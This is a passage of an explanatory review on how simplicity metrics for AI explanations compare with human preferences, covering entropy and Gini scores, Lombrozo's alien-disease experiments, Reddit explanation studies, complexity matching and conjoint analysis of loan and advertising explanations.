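# When people prefer complex explanations: how task and goal decide which explanation quality criteria count

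## What explanation criteria measure and how simplicity is scored

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that produces explanations of what AI systems do, such as why a model rejected a loan application or flagged a scan. Researchers have many methods for producing these explanations and need to tell good explanations from bad ones. They partly rely on scores that a computer can calculate without asking people, and many of these scores improve when an explanation is shorter or uses fewer features.

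People do not always agree with the scores. In several experiments participants chose the more detailed explanation, and in others the extra detail slowed them down or misled them. Whether a simple explanation is also a good one seems to depend on what people want it for. Understanding where the scores differ from people's judgements requires knowing what the scores calculate, which is mostly simple arithmetic.

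A bank's model might refuse an applicant a loan based on six features: debt, missed payments, income, years in the current job, recent credit applications and the age of the oldest account. A feature attribution assigns each feature a share of the refusal, such as 0.6 to debt, 0.3 to missed payments, 0.1 to income and nothing to the rest. A counterfactual explanation names a change in the input that would have changed the output. For example, the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed $9,000 rather than $15,000. Both explanations can be true of the same model. The attribution covers more of what went into the refusal, including the missed payments that the counterfactual omits, but only the counterfactual gives the applicant a target.

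### Criteria and the numbers that stand in for them

A quality criterion is a property that a good explanation ought to have. For example, faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the system does, and compactness is how well it sticks to necessary information without being overwhelming. A metric is a procedure for scoring an explanation numerically on a criterion. Papers often use the same name for a criterion and its metric, which makes the two easy to confuse.

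There is no agreed list of criteria. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta and colleagues, 2022) draws twelve from the conceptual literature and sorts the metrics of 361 papers under them. The twelve include compactness and completeness, which is how much the explanation covers of what the system uses. The paper recommends balancing the two, since improving one tends to worsen the other. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) derives eleven criteria from fifteen earlier surveys, and none of them is the size of the explanation. It also found no threshold values, so a score can be used to rank two explanations but not to decide whether either is good enough. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) has only seven criteria but includes shortness, which it calls parsimony.

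Nauta and colleagues follow Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) in dividing evaluations into those that use experts doing a real task, those that use lay people doing a simplified one, and those that use only a computed proxy. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought proxies were best suited to classes of model that user studies had already shown people can interpret. Practice has been less strict. Nauta and colleagues found that, of 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, 58% included some quantitative evaluation and 22% included a user study. Five years on, Dembinsky and colleagues still describe evaluation in the field as inconsistent and seldom systematic. Their review sorts the metrics of 362 publications into 41 groups, all computable without participants. They acknowledge that parsimony is a proxy and that only a study with humans can evaluate actual interpretability.

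### Four things to measure in people

Studies with participants can measure preference, satisfaction, understanding or task performance. Preference is which of two explanations a loan applicant would rather have, and satisfaction is how adequate she feels one of them is. Understanding is how well her picture of the model (her "mental model" in the literature) matches what the model does. Task performance is how well someone does something measurable with the explanation, such as a loan officer catching wrongful refusals. Understanding and task performance overlap in practice, since researchers often infer understanding from a task such as predicting the model's next output. Understanding also takes time to develop, and *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) lists the accuracy of a user's mental model separately from the time the user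 takes to build it.

In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) arrange these measures in a chain. They hypothesize that good, satisfying explanations produce a good mental model, which in turn produces appropriate trust and good performance. To measure satisfaction, they built a questionnaire whose wording matters for debates about simplicity. Raters judged nine candidate items, including that the explanation "has sufficient detail" and "seems complete". Only one item, that the explanation "contains irrelevant details", counted against excess. Many of the 35 raters found that item confusing, and Hoffman and colleagues dropped it and recalculated.

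The researchers then tested the scale on explanations that experts had written to be good and others that the researchers themselves had written to be bad. The bad ones were sparse and included irrelevant details and some false statements. Eight volunteers gave the good versions 42.75 points on average and the bad ones 30.00, a difference of marginal statistical significance. Because the three defects were combined, we can't tell from the ratings how much sparseness alone lowered the scores. But the scale has items for sufficiency and completeness and none for excess, so the scale itself favors fuller explanations. When people report more satisfaction with a longer explanation than a simplicity metric would predict, some of the gap may come from the questionnaire.

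Satisfaction ratings do not always distinguish explanations that teach people something from those that don't. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people choose the best age to claim US Social Security benefits in invented cases. One group of 63 practised without explanations, another got "placebic" explanations that contained no new information, and the third got explanations of how the underlying calculator works. All three groups then took a test without help. Participants rated the placebic and informative explanations as equally satisfying, but the informative group made smaller errors on the test than the placebic group (p = .0025). Compared with the group that had no explanations, the informative group did not make significantly smaller errors (p = .0733), but it did earn significantly more bonus money, which depended on accuracy (p = .0362).

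### Counting features, rules and changes

The simplest way to score simplicity is to count something, and the online metric catalogue of DFKI, the German research centre where Dembinsky and colleagues work, lists different counts for different kinds of explanation. Researchers measure a decision tree by its depth, nodes or leaves, and a set of rules by the number of rules or of conditions in each. They can count the words or sentences in a prose explanation, and in a feature attribution they count the features whose share exceeds some threshold. Some have used file size in bytes, on the theory that sparse explanations compress better. Complexity scores from different papers may therefore have little in common.

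Rosenfeld (2021), in *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, turns two such counts into penalties. His R is the number of rules in the explanation and his F the number of features that go into it. Either one costs

$$\lambda \cdot \max(0,\ \text{size} - c),$$

which one subtracts from a performance figure such as accuracy. Here $c$ is the size up to which an explanation goes free, and $\lambda$ is the price of each further rule or feature. In Rosenfeld's own example $\lambda$ is 0.005, $c$ is 1 and the explanation has five rules, so four of them cost something and the penalty is 0.02. Raise $c$ to 5 and the penalty disappears. He suggests that $c$ might sit at around 7, with further studies for each goal and task. He would also let a constructed feature count as one, provided the intended user understands it as well as a plain one.

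The simplicity of a counterfactual is usually measured by sparsity, the number of features whose values differ between the original input and the altered one. Our applicant's counterfactual changes only her debt, so it scores 1. Suppose the model would also have approved her with $2,000 less debt, one fewer recent credit application and three more months in her job. That counterfactual scores 3, so it counts as less simple, though she might find it much easier to achieve. Nauta and colleagues place how much has to change under compactness, and how hard the change is for the user under a separate criterion, context.

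### Entropy and the Gini index

Counting the features in an attribution requires an arbitrary cut-off. Two other scores avoid this by measuring how evenly the attribution is spread across the features.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, begin by turning the attributions $a_1, \dots, a_d$ into shares that sum to one, dropping any minus signs on the way:

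$$p_i = \frac{|a_i|}{\sum_j |a_j|}.$$

Their measure of complexity is the entropy of these shares,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where a share of zero contributes nothing. If one feature holds all the credit, $H$ is 0. If all $d$ features hold equal credit, $H$ reaches its maximum, $\ln d$. The unit is the nat, which means little to most people, but $e^H$ has a more homely reading: it is the number of equally weighted features that would give the same entropy.

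Bhatt and colleagues give a small example in which one explanation assigns (−1, 0) to two features and another assigns (0, 1). Each has complexity 0, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the highest complexity that two features allow, $\ln 2$ or about 0.69. Averaging two simple explanations can therefore produce one that is as complex as possible, and Bhatt and colleagues design procedures that combine explanations while keeping entropy low. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) uses the same formula for language tasks. Sources differ on which criterion the formula measures. DFKI's catalogue lists entropy as a measure of an explanation's size, while Nauta and colleagues put it under covariate complexity, as a sign of how noisy an explanation is and how easily one could memorise it.

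The Gini index, familiar from the study of income inequality, runs the other way: high values mean sparse. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, a paper that reached its conference version in 2020, apply it to the absolute values of the attributions. With the shares in ascending order, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(d)}$, the standard formula is

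$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} p_{(k)}\,\frac{d-k+\tfrac12}{d}.$$

Equal shares give 0. A single feature with all the credit gives $1 - 1/d$, which approaches 1 as the number of features grows.

Chalasani and colleagues used the index to measure how attributions change when a model is trained to withstand small input changes designed to mislead it. In image classifiers and tabular models, this training made attributions sparser, by 0.06 on handwritten digits and 0.17 on a spam dataset, and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in both cases. They use a loan decision to motivate the work, writing that customers, data scientists and regulators would all like the reason in simple terms, but their experiments did not test this with any customers or regulators.

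### Why reward simplicity

The most common reason given for favoring simple explanations is limited mental capacity. Dembinsky and colleagues cite George Miller's 1956 paper on how much people can hold in mind at once, which is also the source of Rosenfeld's figure of 7. Bhatt and colleagues argue that an explanation using every feature may be faithful but too difficult for the user, especially when there are many features. That is hard to dispute for a model with two hundred inputs or, in Rosenfeld's example, a decision tree with thousands of rules. The argument is weaker for choosing three features over six, since both are below Miller's seven.

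Reading time also matters, since Dembinsky and colleagues want explanations that people can understand quickly as well as easily. An explanation can also be redundant. If a model has both monthly and annual income among its inputs, an explanation that lists both repeats the same information. Nauta and colleagues record separate metrics for such overlap, which are needed because entropy does not distinguish a duplicate from a new reason. If the applicant's 0.6 for debt is split into 0.3 and 0.3, entropy rises by about 0.42, whether the second 0.3 belongs to a restatement of the same debt or to a reason new to her.

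Some authors go further and treat simplicity as a sign of truth. Rosenfeld appeals to Occam's razor and to the assumption that fairly simple rules govern the world. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining why an image classifier chose one class over another, treats a sparser map of important pixels as more likely to be correct, and partly for that reason compares methods by their Gini index. But it also notes that one method may have scored well because it wrongly hid some key features. Wrongly hiding features improves the index as much as correctly leaving them out.

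Simplicity metrics and human preference do not reliably err in the same direction, although they would if people were generally biased towards simple explanations. Nauta and colleagues report that several researchers object to user studies because they think human judges strongly favour simple explanations that match their expectations, and so would penalise the methods closest to what the network does.

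### Two attributions for one refusal

Dembinsky and colleagues point out that different methods can explain the same model and input differently. For example, attribution A from the start of this section gives six features shares of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, while another method might produce attribution B, which gives the same features shares of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

The entropy of A is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.90 nats. The entropy of B is about 1.70, close to the maximum of 1.79 for six features. These values are equivalent to about two and a half equally weighted features for A and five and a half for B. The Gini index of A is 1 − 2 × (0.1 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.5)/6, or 0.67, and that of B is 0.23. A is much simpler than B on both scores, but the counts do not all give the same result.

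| Score | A | B | Simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features with any credit | 3 | 6 | A |
| Features with a share above 0.25 | 2 | 1 | B |
| Rosenfeld's penalty on features, λ = 0.005, c = 1 | 0.010 | 0.025 | A |
| Rosenfeld's penalty on features, λ = 0.005, c = 7 | 0 | 0 | tie |
| Entropy (lower is simpler) | 0.90 | 1.70 | A |
| Gini index (higher is simpler) | 0.67 | 0.23 | A |

A cut-off of 0.25 reverses the order, and the allowance that Rosenfeld suggests for memory reasons removes the difference. Adding six features to the model that receive no credit in A raises A's Gini index from 0.67 to 0.83, although the explanation has not changed and its entropy stays at 0.90. This is one reason to be careful when comparing Gini values across datasets. Chalasani and colleagues, whose digit images are mostly black pixels, reported improvements over an ordinary model instead of raw values.

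Neither entropy nor the Gini index measures which of the two explanations is true. Suppose the bank's model adds up contributions in the proportions that B gives. Then A assigns nothing to three features that together account for 30% of the refusal. Bhatt and colleagues' faithfulness metric resets a group of features to neutral values, measures how far the output moves, and correlates that movement with the credit the explanation gave the group. B scores a perfect 1, and A scores 0.94 for groups of any fixed size from one feature to five. Because A's score is only slightly lower even on this metric, someone who weighed faithfulness and simplicity scores together could easily prefer the wrong explanation.

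$H$ and $G$ depend only on the absolute values of six numbers, not on their labels. Both scores would stay the same if the 0.6 belonged to the age of the oldest account instead of debt, if the decision were an approval instead of a refusal, or if it surprised everyone who knew the applicant. They are the same for a loan officer with twenty years' experience and a first-time borrower. They are also the same for an applicant who wants one thing to work on, for whom A may be plenty, and for an auditor checking whether recent credit applications had any influence, who would learn from A that they had none.

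Rosenfeld counts this kind of independence as a strength. He argues that because his metrics do not depend on the task, nobody can bend them to confirm that a favoured explanation works. That is a real danger in user studies when an explanation pleases people but misdescribes the model. The argument has force for faithfulness, since what the model did is the same whoever is asking. It applies poorly to size, because how many features are too many depends on readers and their purposes. Rosenfeld's formula allows for this through the constants $c$ and $\lambda$, whose values he leaves to later studies, including user studies.

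## Alien diseases and everyday questions: when people favour more causes

In appealing to Occam's razor, Rosenfeld claims that fairly simple rules govern the world. Whether people prefer simple explanations is a separate question, which psychologists have studied by asking about alien diseases, baseball teams and China's one-child policy. In some experiments nearly everyone chose one cause over two, while in others people gave higher ratings to answers that listed more causes. Most of these researchers measure complexity by the number of causes in an explanation, though some use its length or ask people to rate how complex it is.

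### One disease or two

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to imagine being a doctor on the planet Zorg. An alien called Treda has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease always causes only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection always causes only the spots. Nothing else causes either symptom. Treda could have Tritchet's, or Morad's and Humel together, and the students had to pick the most satisfying explanation. Because the diseases were invented, the students could not rely on knowledge of real ones. Of the students who saw this problem, 96% chose Tritchet's.

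This doesn't yet show that people like simplicity for its own sake. If the three diseases are about equally rare, an alien is more likely to have one disease than two, and 39% of those who chose Tritchet's gave probability as their reason. Another 39% said that Tritchet's alone could explain both symptoms, and only 17% cited simplicity itself.

Lombrozo therefore told another 144 students how many of Zorg's 750 aliens had each disease. The single disease always affected 50 aliens, and she varied the numbers for the other two. In the most extreme version, 610 aliens had one and 620 had the other. If the diseases occur independently, about 504 aliens have both, which makes the pair ten times as probable as the single disease. Even so, 39% of the students found the single disease more satisfying.

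The table compares choices in five of her eight versions with two calculations. The first assumes students choose in proportion to the odds, so a third pick the single disease when it has a one-in-three chance of being right. The second assumes the same, but starts by treating the single disease as four times more probable than the numbers imply.

| Aliens with both other diseases | Students choosing the single disease | Expected from the odds | Expected with a 4 to 1 head start |
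|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 94% | 98% |
| 56 | 89% | 47% | 78% |
| 73 | 61% | 41% | 73% |
| 100 | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| 504 | 39% | 9% | 28% |

Each version had only 18 students, so the individual rows are rough (39% is seven people). Across all eight versions, Lombrozo estimated the head start at about 4 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 6. The students gave the numbers about as much weight as probability theory requires, but they started with a bias towards one cause. They switched to the complex explanation somewhere between odds of two to one and ten to one in its favour, and at ten to one most had already changed. Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, describe her result as stronger than this, writing that people changed their preference only when the complex explanation was at least ten times more probable.

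The bias may arise partly because people overlook the causes an explanation leaves out. In the ten-to-one version, each of the other two diseases affects more than four fifths of the aliens, so an alien with only the single disease would be very rare, perhaps one or two in the whole population. The psychologist Vrantsidis says in a Neuroscience News report on her later research that considering absent or unmentioned causes can help people avoid oversimplifying.

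In a third experiment, 108 students saw how common each disease was instead of being given numbers. For each disease, they watched 75 aliens go by on a screen, some with a visible sign of infection such as a red dot on the forehead. The single disease's head start shrank to about 2 to 1, but 41% still chose it when the pair was ten times as probable. Lombrozo then asked the students to estimate how common each disease was. The single disease affected about 7% of the aliens. When the pair was twice as probable, those who had chosen the single disease estimated 19% on average, and those who had chosen the pair estimated 8%. When the pair was ten times as probable, the estimates were 29% and 10%. This second difference was not significant alone (p = .11), but the difference was significant when she combined the two versions. Lombrozo argues that the choice of explanation distorted the estimate,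 because the overestimates appeared only where the single disease was improbable. This would mean that liking a simple explanation can change how people remember the evidence against it.

The bias mostly went away when students were told how many aliens had both diseases. In the version where that number was about 73, 61% of students had chosen the single disease when they had to multiply to get the number themselves. Only 17% of a new group chose it when given the number. Another group was asked for the "most likely" explanation without being given the number, and 46% chose the single disease, which was not significantly different from 61%. Most students could have calculated the number, since 69% of those in the second experiment solved a similar problem when asked to. They seem to have relied on simplicity instead of a calculation they did not think to make.

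### Answers from Reddit

Few questions outside a laboratory come with a complete list of causes that always produce their effects. In 2017 Jeffrey Zemla and three colleagues published a study of explanations from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for answers in plain language. According to the Psychonomic Society's *The Progress of Understanding Explanations*, the questions included why college tuition has increased and why doctors sometimes catch Ebola from their patients.

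In the first experiment, 235 people each read one of 24 answers and rated its quality and twenty other attributes. Answers rated as more complex also had higher quality ratings (R = .49, p = .03), although the researchers had expected people to prefer simpler answers.

An answer can seem complex for several reasons, so the researchers drew a causal diagram of each answer and counted its root causes, the causes it leaves unexplained. Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, likewise treat an explanation as simple when it has few unexplained causes. On Reddit, answers with more root causes (R = .64) or more words (R = .60) had higher ratings. The average number of steps between a root cause and the event had little relation to ratings (R = .08). People seem to have valued several separate causes more than a longer chain of steps from one cause to the result.

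These correlations are based on 24 answers, and with twenty attributes a few will look significant by chance. Six attributes remained significant after a strict correction for this, including whether the parts of the answer fit together and whether it had gaps. Rated complexity was not one of them, so its R of .49 is fairly weak evidence on its own.

The second experiment is stronger because it controlled the number of causes. The researchers wrote two answers to each of six questions and made a third by joining them. One question was why China's population was not decreasing after 35 years of the one-child policy. The first answer was that the policy exempted ethnic minorities and rural populations. The second was that Chinese people were living longer and that wealthier couples could pay the fines. Ninety people each rated one of the three versions for every question.

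On all six questions, people rated the joined answer higher than the two separate answers taken together, and 75 of the 90 participants rated joined answers higher on average. The joined answer was also rated significantly higher than the better of the two separate answers on three questions, including the one about China. This difference was nearly significant on a question about ships and not significant on questions about plague and vaccines. The joined answer did not do worse on any question, even though most joined answers had more mechanisms than participants had said beforehand that a good answer should have.

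Higher ratings did not depend on the extra causes being true. The researchers note that China's death rate had risen slightly since the policy began, which is evidence against a falling death rate as a cause of population growth. Participants apparently assumed that the causes in an answer were true and judged how well they explained the event.

### Making the event seem inevitable

The researchers proposed that people want enough causes to make the event seem inevitable, and adding a cause usually makes the event more likely. This preference can't favour either explanation in the alien problem, because Tritchet's syndrome always produces both of Treda's symptoms, and so do the other two diseases together. The proposal implies that people should stop preferring extra causes once the listed causes guarantee the event, but the 2017 experiments did not test this.

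A commentary from the Psychonomic Society, *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?*, suggests that people may instead favour more causes because they have learned that events of this kind usually have several. The participants' expectations fit this reading. Before seeing any answers to the six questions, they rated how many mechanisms a good answer should have, from 1 (only one) to 7 (many), and their averages ranged from 3.8 to 5.7. Someone who expects several causes will probably find a single one inadequate, whether or not she cares about inevitability.

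Wang and Zhu (2019), in *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations*, tried to distinguish a preference for enough causes from a preference for more causes. They asked 80 Chinese college students why an unmanned sailboat, carried by a current and then blown by a wind, ended up where it did. The options included the current alone, the wind alone, the two together, and the two together with the boat itself. About three quarters of the students chose the current and the wind, and 13 of the 80 added the boat. Wang and Zhu conclude that people want an explanation to be sufficient and see no benefit in going beyond that. But they also say that the boat is not a cause of its own movement. Their result shows that most people will reject an irrelevant addition, but leaves open whether they would reject a third real cause after two sufficient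 ones.

In 2023 Zemla, Sloman and colleagues, in *Not so simple! Causal mechanisms increase preference for complex explanations*, tested whether people judge explanations differently when they describe how their causes work. Saying that Morad's disease causes sore minttels gives a cause but no mechanism. Across five experiments, people were less inclined to prefer the simpler explanation when the explanations included mechanisms. The researchers propose that people often judge competing explanations by which is more probably correct, but that mechanisms let them judge how fully an explanation describes what happened. An explanation with two causes has more causal links to describe than an explanation with one, so describing them can improve it more.

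This partly explains why the two lines of research disagree. Lombrozo's students learned nothing about how the diseases produced their symptoms, so a second disease added nothing to their understanding of Treda's case. Readers of the answer about rich couples paying fines do learn something about how the policy worked in practice.

### Length, expertise and added content

The joined answers had more causes than the separate ones, but they were also longer, and participants rated them as more detailed. Any of these differences could have raised the ratings. The first Reddit experiment helps somewhat because its answers varied in length and number of causes independently. Each predicted quality when the researchers included both. But when they added ratings of how well the answer was written, length no longer predicted quality (p = .27) and the number of root causes fell just short of significance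 (p = .08). Long answers tended to seem well written, and 24 answers are too few to separate these influences confidently.

Answers that seemed more complex also tended to seem more expert (R = .55), so complexity might improve ratings indirectly by making the writer look knowledgeable. A test of this indirect effect was suggestive but not significant (p = .088). When the researchers considered perceived expertise, length, the number of root causes and rated complexity together, the first three predicted quality but rated complexity no longer did. Perceived expertise may explain some of the appeal of answers that feel complex, but it doesn't seem to explain why people preferred answers that listed more causes.

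Another commentary, the Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation*, connects expertise with the problem of testimony, which is how people decide whether to believe what others tell them. Someone reading a stranger's answer about Ebola usually can't check it. If people who know a subject tend to mention more of its causes, a reader can reasonably take a fuller answer as a sign that the writer knows the subject. But a writer who knew little could give the same impression by adding causes that sound plausible.

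A joined answer also contains everything in both separate answers. A reader who believes both halves loses only a little reading time by preferring it, and may learn something relevant from the second half. So the experiment shows that people like additional relevant content, but it can't show that they like complexity when the amount of useful information stays the same. One way to test this would be to lengthen a single-cause answer with true statements that explain nothing. If people rated the padded answer as highly as the joined one, the number of causes would not explain their preference.

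The closest evidence concerns details. Some philosophers hold that an explanation improves when it leaves out whatever made no difference to whether the event occurred. Bechlivanidis, Lagnado and colleagues (2017), in *Concreteness and abstraction in everyday explanation*, compared this advice with people's judgements and found that people sometimes prefer the more concrete explanation, which keeps such details. People who prefer a longer explanation may therefore be responding to its extra detail rather than to the number of causes.

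Which details make a difference depends on the question. In a talk on this work, Bechlivanidis and colleagues contrast asking why there was an accident at all with asking why it happened at 16:02:34.726 rather than four tenths of a second later. A car's exact speed might be irrelevant to the first question but essential to the second. They also give two answers to why Willie Sutton robbed banks: that banks are where the money is, and that he loved doing it. The first is a good answer for someone wondering why he chose banks, and the second for someone wondering why he was a robber.

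### Matching the explanation to the event

Lim and Oppenheimer propose that both sides are partly right, because people want an explanation to be as complex as the event it explains. They call this complexity matching. People therefore want a simple explanation for a simple event, such as an alien falling ill, and a more complex one for a complicated event, such as population growth in China. The idea first appeared in Lim's doctoral thesis (2018), which reports five studies, and the 2020 paper reports four.

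The first study had 286 participants and used four invented scenarios about a company, a university, a baseball team and an employee. In the complex version of the university scenario, Friedman University has entered a national top twenty, 90% of its graduating students have jobs or places in graduate school, and its new students have excellent grades. Each simple version mentions only one of these successes. Before seeing any explanations, participants predicted how complex a satisfying one would be, on a scale from 1 to 9. They expected complex events to need more complex explanations, with an average rating of 5.59 for complex versions and 4.95 for simple ones.

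In the second study, 201 people wrote explanations of the same scenarios. Two raters who did not know which version each writer had seen scored explanations of complex events as more complex, averaging 4.53 against 4.04 on a ten-point scale. These averages are hard to reconcile with the paper's breakdown by scenario, where no average is above 4.26, although the breakdown shows a difference in the same direction. Explanations of complex events were also longer, at about 31 words compared with 26.

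People did not give significantly more causes for complex events (1.29 on average) than for simple ones (1.26), and reading difficulty was also about the same. The raters' complexity scores correlated at .87 with word count and at .45 with the number of causes, so they mainly reflected length. Lim and Oppenheimer suggest that people described the same number of causes in more depth. Even so, their scenarios differed in how many facts needed explaining, and the most direct way to match that difference would have been to add causes.

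The third study is the most important of the four because its 523 participants rated how satisfied they were with actual explanations. It used two of the scenarios from the second study and a selection of the explanations, ranging from the simplest to the most complex. For each additional point of rated complexity, satisfaction rose by 0.52 points on a nine-point scale for complex events and by 0.24 points for simple ones.

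The difference between the slopes is statistically significant and in the direction that matching predicts. But both slopes are positive, so greater complexity raised satisfaction even with explanations of simple events. It should have lowered satisfaction if people wanted simple explanations for those events. Lim and Oppenheimer describe the support for their hypothesis as "modest" and conclude that people have both a general preference for complexity and a preference for matching. The selected explanations also contained only one or two causes each, whichever event they explained. The study therefore shows that people like more elaborate explanations, especially for complex events, but it provides little evidence about how many causes they want.

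The difference in slopes might also arise because people want each fact accounted for, even if they have no view about how complex an explanation should be. Three successes take more explaining than one, so a short explanation of three is more likely to leave something out.

Lim and Oppenheimer's fourth study addressed a version of this problem by giving 253 people scenarios that always contained two facts, which were both good, both bad, or mixed. Participants found the mixed scenarios more complex and predicted that they would need more complex explanations (5.67 versus 5.15 on the nine-point scale). The number of facts to cover cannot explain this result. However, participants were again making predictions, so the study does not show that they would be more satisfied with a complex explanation of a mixed event.

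Matching may not explain the alien experiments either. If an event's complexity is the number of facts to explain, as in the first three studies, two diseases would seem to match Treda's two symptoms better than one disease would, yet people overwhelmingly chose one. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, Liquin and Lombrozo (2019) found that 544 adults preferred one cause over two most strongly when the causes had to explain two independent effects. The preference was modest when two causes would have had to work together to produce a single effect. If people simply matched causes to effects, the preference for one cause should have been weaker with two effects. The two problems differ in other ways, though, since in the first a single cause connects effects that would otherwise seem unrelated.

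### Prior probability and fit to the evidence

Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, suggest that people use the number of causes to estimate two things that pull in opposite directions. The first is the prior probability of an explanation, which is how probable its causes were before anyone saw the evidence. The second is the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if those causes were present. Bayes' theorem combines them. For a simple explanation $S$, a complex explanation $C$ and evidence $E$,

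$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(C \mid E)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(C)} \times \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid C)}.$$

One of their examples is a patient who is sneezing and has a stomach ache. A cold is common, but most people with colds don't have stomach aches. Having both allergies and a stomach virus is less common, but would probably produce both symptoms. Suppose the prior probability is 0.10 for a cold and 0.03 for the pair, and the likelihood of the two symptoms is 0.4 with a cold and 0.9 with the pair. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.040 for the cold and 0.027 for the pair, so the cold is the better explanation by about three to two. If the likelihood of the symptoms with a cold were below 0.27, the pair would be the better explanation, even though a cold would still be more than three times as common. With a likelihood of 0.2, for example, the product for the cold would be 0.020.

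People rarely know these probabilities. Johnson and colleagues propose that people instead use two rules of thumb, or "opponent heuristics": explanations with fewer causes have a higher prior probability, and explanations with more causes fit the evidence better. Both are often sound, because two rare things seldom happen together and each added cause is another chance to account for some of the evidence.

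Their first study tested the two rules separately with a problem about elves, in which one disease can cause two symptoms and two other diseases can each cause one of them. The problem did not say how common the diseases were or how often they caused symptoms. One group judged whether a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have only the single disease or both of the others. On a scale from −5 for the single disease to 5 for the pair, their average was −2.19. Another group judged which of two elves, one with the single disease and one with the pair, was more likely to develop both symptoms. Their average was 1.41. So people thought the single disease was more common than the pair, but that the pair was more likely to cause both symptoms.

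If people use complexity to judge fit, complexity should matter less when the fit is already certain. Johnson and colleagues tested this with a version of the Treda problem. People preferred the single disease in every version, but less strongly when the diseases didn't always cause their symptoms. The average preference was −3.81 on the same scale when the diseases always caused their symptoms, as in Lombrozo's experiments. It was −3.00, −2.50 and −2.48 when each disease in the pair caused its symptom only 90%, 80% or 70% of the time. The researchers set how often the single disease caused its symptoms so that the two explanations fitted about equally well in every version.

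A supplementary study with 415 people suggests that this may not be because two causes became more attractive. When participants rated the probability of each explanation separately, the average for the single disease fell from 76.5% to 70.5% with unreliable causes, but the average for the pair stayed about the same (51.2% and 50.1%). If people were using complexity as a sign of good fit, we might expect the pair's rating to rise. Johnson and colleagues reply that this result is hard to interpret on its own, because participants did not know how common the diseases were and could have assumed different rates in the two versions.

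People's judgements also depended on the subject matter. Two further studies used problems about physical systems such as ultraviolet waves, social systems such as volleyball teams, living things, and artifacts. For physical problems, people thought single causes had a higher prior probability than two causes (−1.11) but fitted almost equally well (0.10). For social problems, they thought two causes fitted better (1.00) and saw almost no difference in prior probability (0.08). When other participants chose between complete explanations, they preferred the single cause most strongly for physical problems and least strongly for social ones.

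Still, participants on average preferred the single cause in every subject area, whether or not the causes were reliable. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that this is a difficulty for the theory. If people see two social causes as just as probable as one and a better fit, they should prefer two overall, but in the final study they didn't. One possible reason is that the problems stated exact probabilities, which may have made participants less likely to rely on complexity as a guide to fit.

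The theory plausibly explains why the alien and Reddit experiments came out differently. Lombrozo made every disease certain to cause its symptoms, so the two explanations fitted equally well and differed only in prior probability. People reading answers from Reddit seem to have assumed that the causes were real, so prior probability was irrelevant and they judged how well the causes accounted for the event. The Reddit questions were also mostly about social matters, where people are more willing to accept several causes. Opponent heuristics can also explain the results for the alien with two symptoms more easily than complexity matching can. But their supporters have not yet shown that people switch from one cause to two for the reasons the theory gives, and Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) describe three ways that simplicity could affect judgements, only one of which is as a cue to priors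 and likelihoods.

Statistics can also lead people to favour more causes. Neuroscience News' *Why We’re Wired to Love Simple Solutions* reports a series of experiments in which 2,820 participants compared simple and complex methods of producing an outcome, either as explanations of why it had happened or as ways to bring it about. For both purposes, participants preferred the simple method when they had no statistics, but information about how reliable or widespread the causes were often weakened and reversed that preference. The researchers suggest that people may judge explanations much as they judge methods for achieving a goal. Someone who wants a reliable result has good reason to accept a method with a second component, and may accept a second cause in an explanation for the same reason.

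## Advertisements and loans: three reasons or six

A bank that explains its refusals has to decide how many reasons to list. The Reddit answers suggest that customers might like several, but people wrote those answers, and an algorithm would generate the bank's reasons. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) used a market research method to find out which explanations of algorithmic decisions people prefer. Among other things, they varied whether an explanation had three features or six.

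### Choosing between whole explanations

The method is called choice-based conjoint analysis. A laptop maker might use it to learn how much buyers care about price, weight and battery life. People see pairs of complete laptops and say which they would take. The lighter one may also cost more, so each choice involves a trade-off. After enough choices, a statistical model can estimate how much each property contributed to those choices. The value it gives to one level of one property, such as a weight of one kilogram, is called a part-worth.

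Ramon and colleagues treated explanations as the products and gave them three attributes. The format was either a counterfactual or a ranking of features by importance. A ranking could list only the features that pushed towards the decision (one-sided) or also include those that pushed against it (two-sided). Complexity was the number of features. Specificity was whether the features were particular, such as visits to basketballnews.com, or general, such as visits to sports websites.

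In one question, a consumer called Vero sees a fashion advertisement because of her browsing. One explanation is a counterfactual with three general features, including fashion websites. The other is a one-sided ranking of six specific sites, including fashionata.com. Participants said which explanation they would prefer if they were Vero.

The model adds up the part-worths of each explanation to get its total value, $V$. The probability that someone chooses the first explanation over the second is then

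$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_1 - V_2)}}.$$

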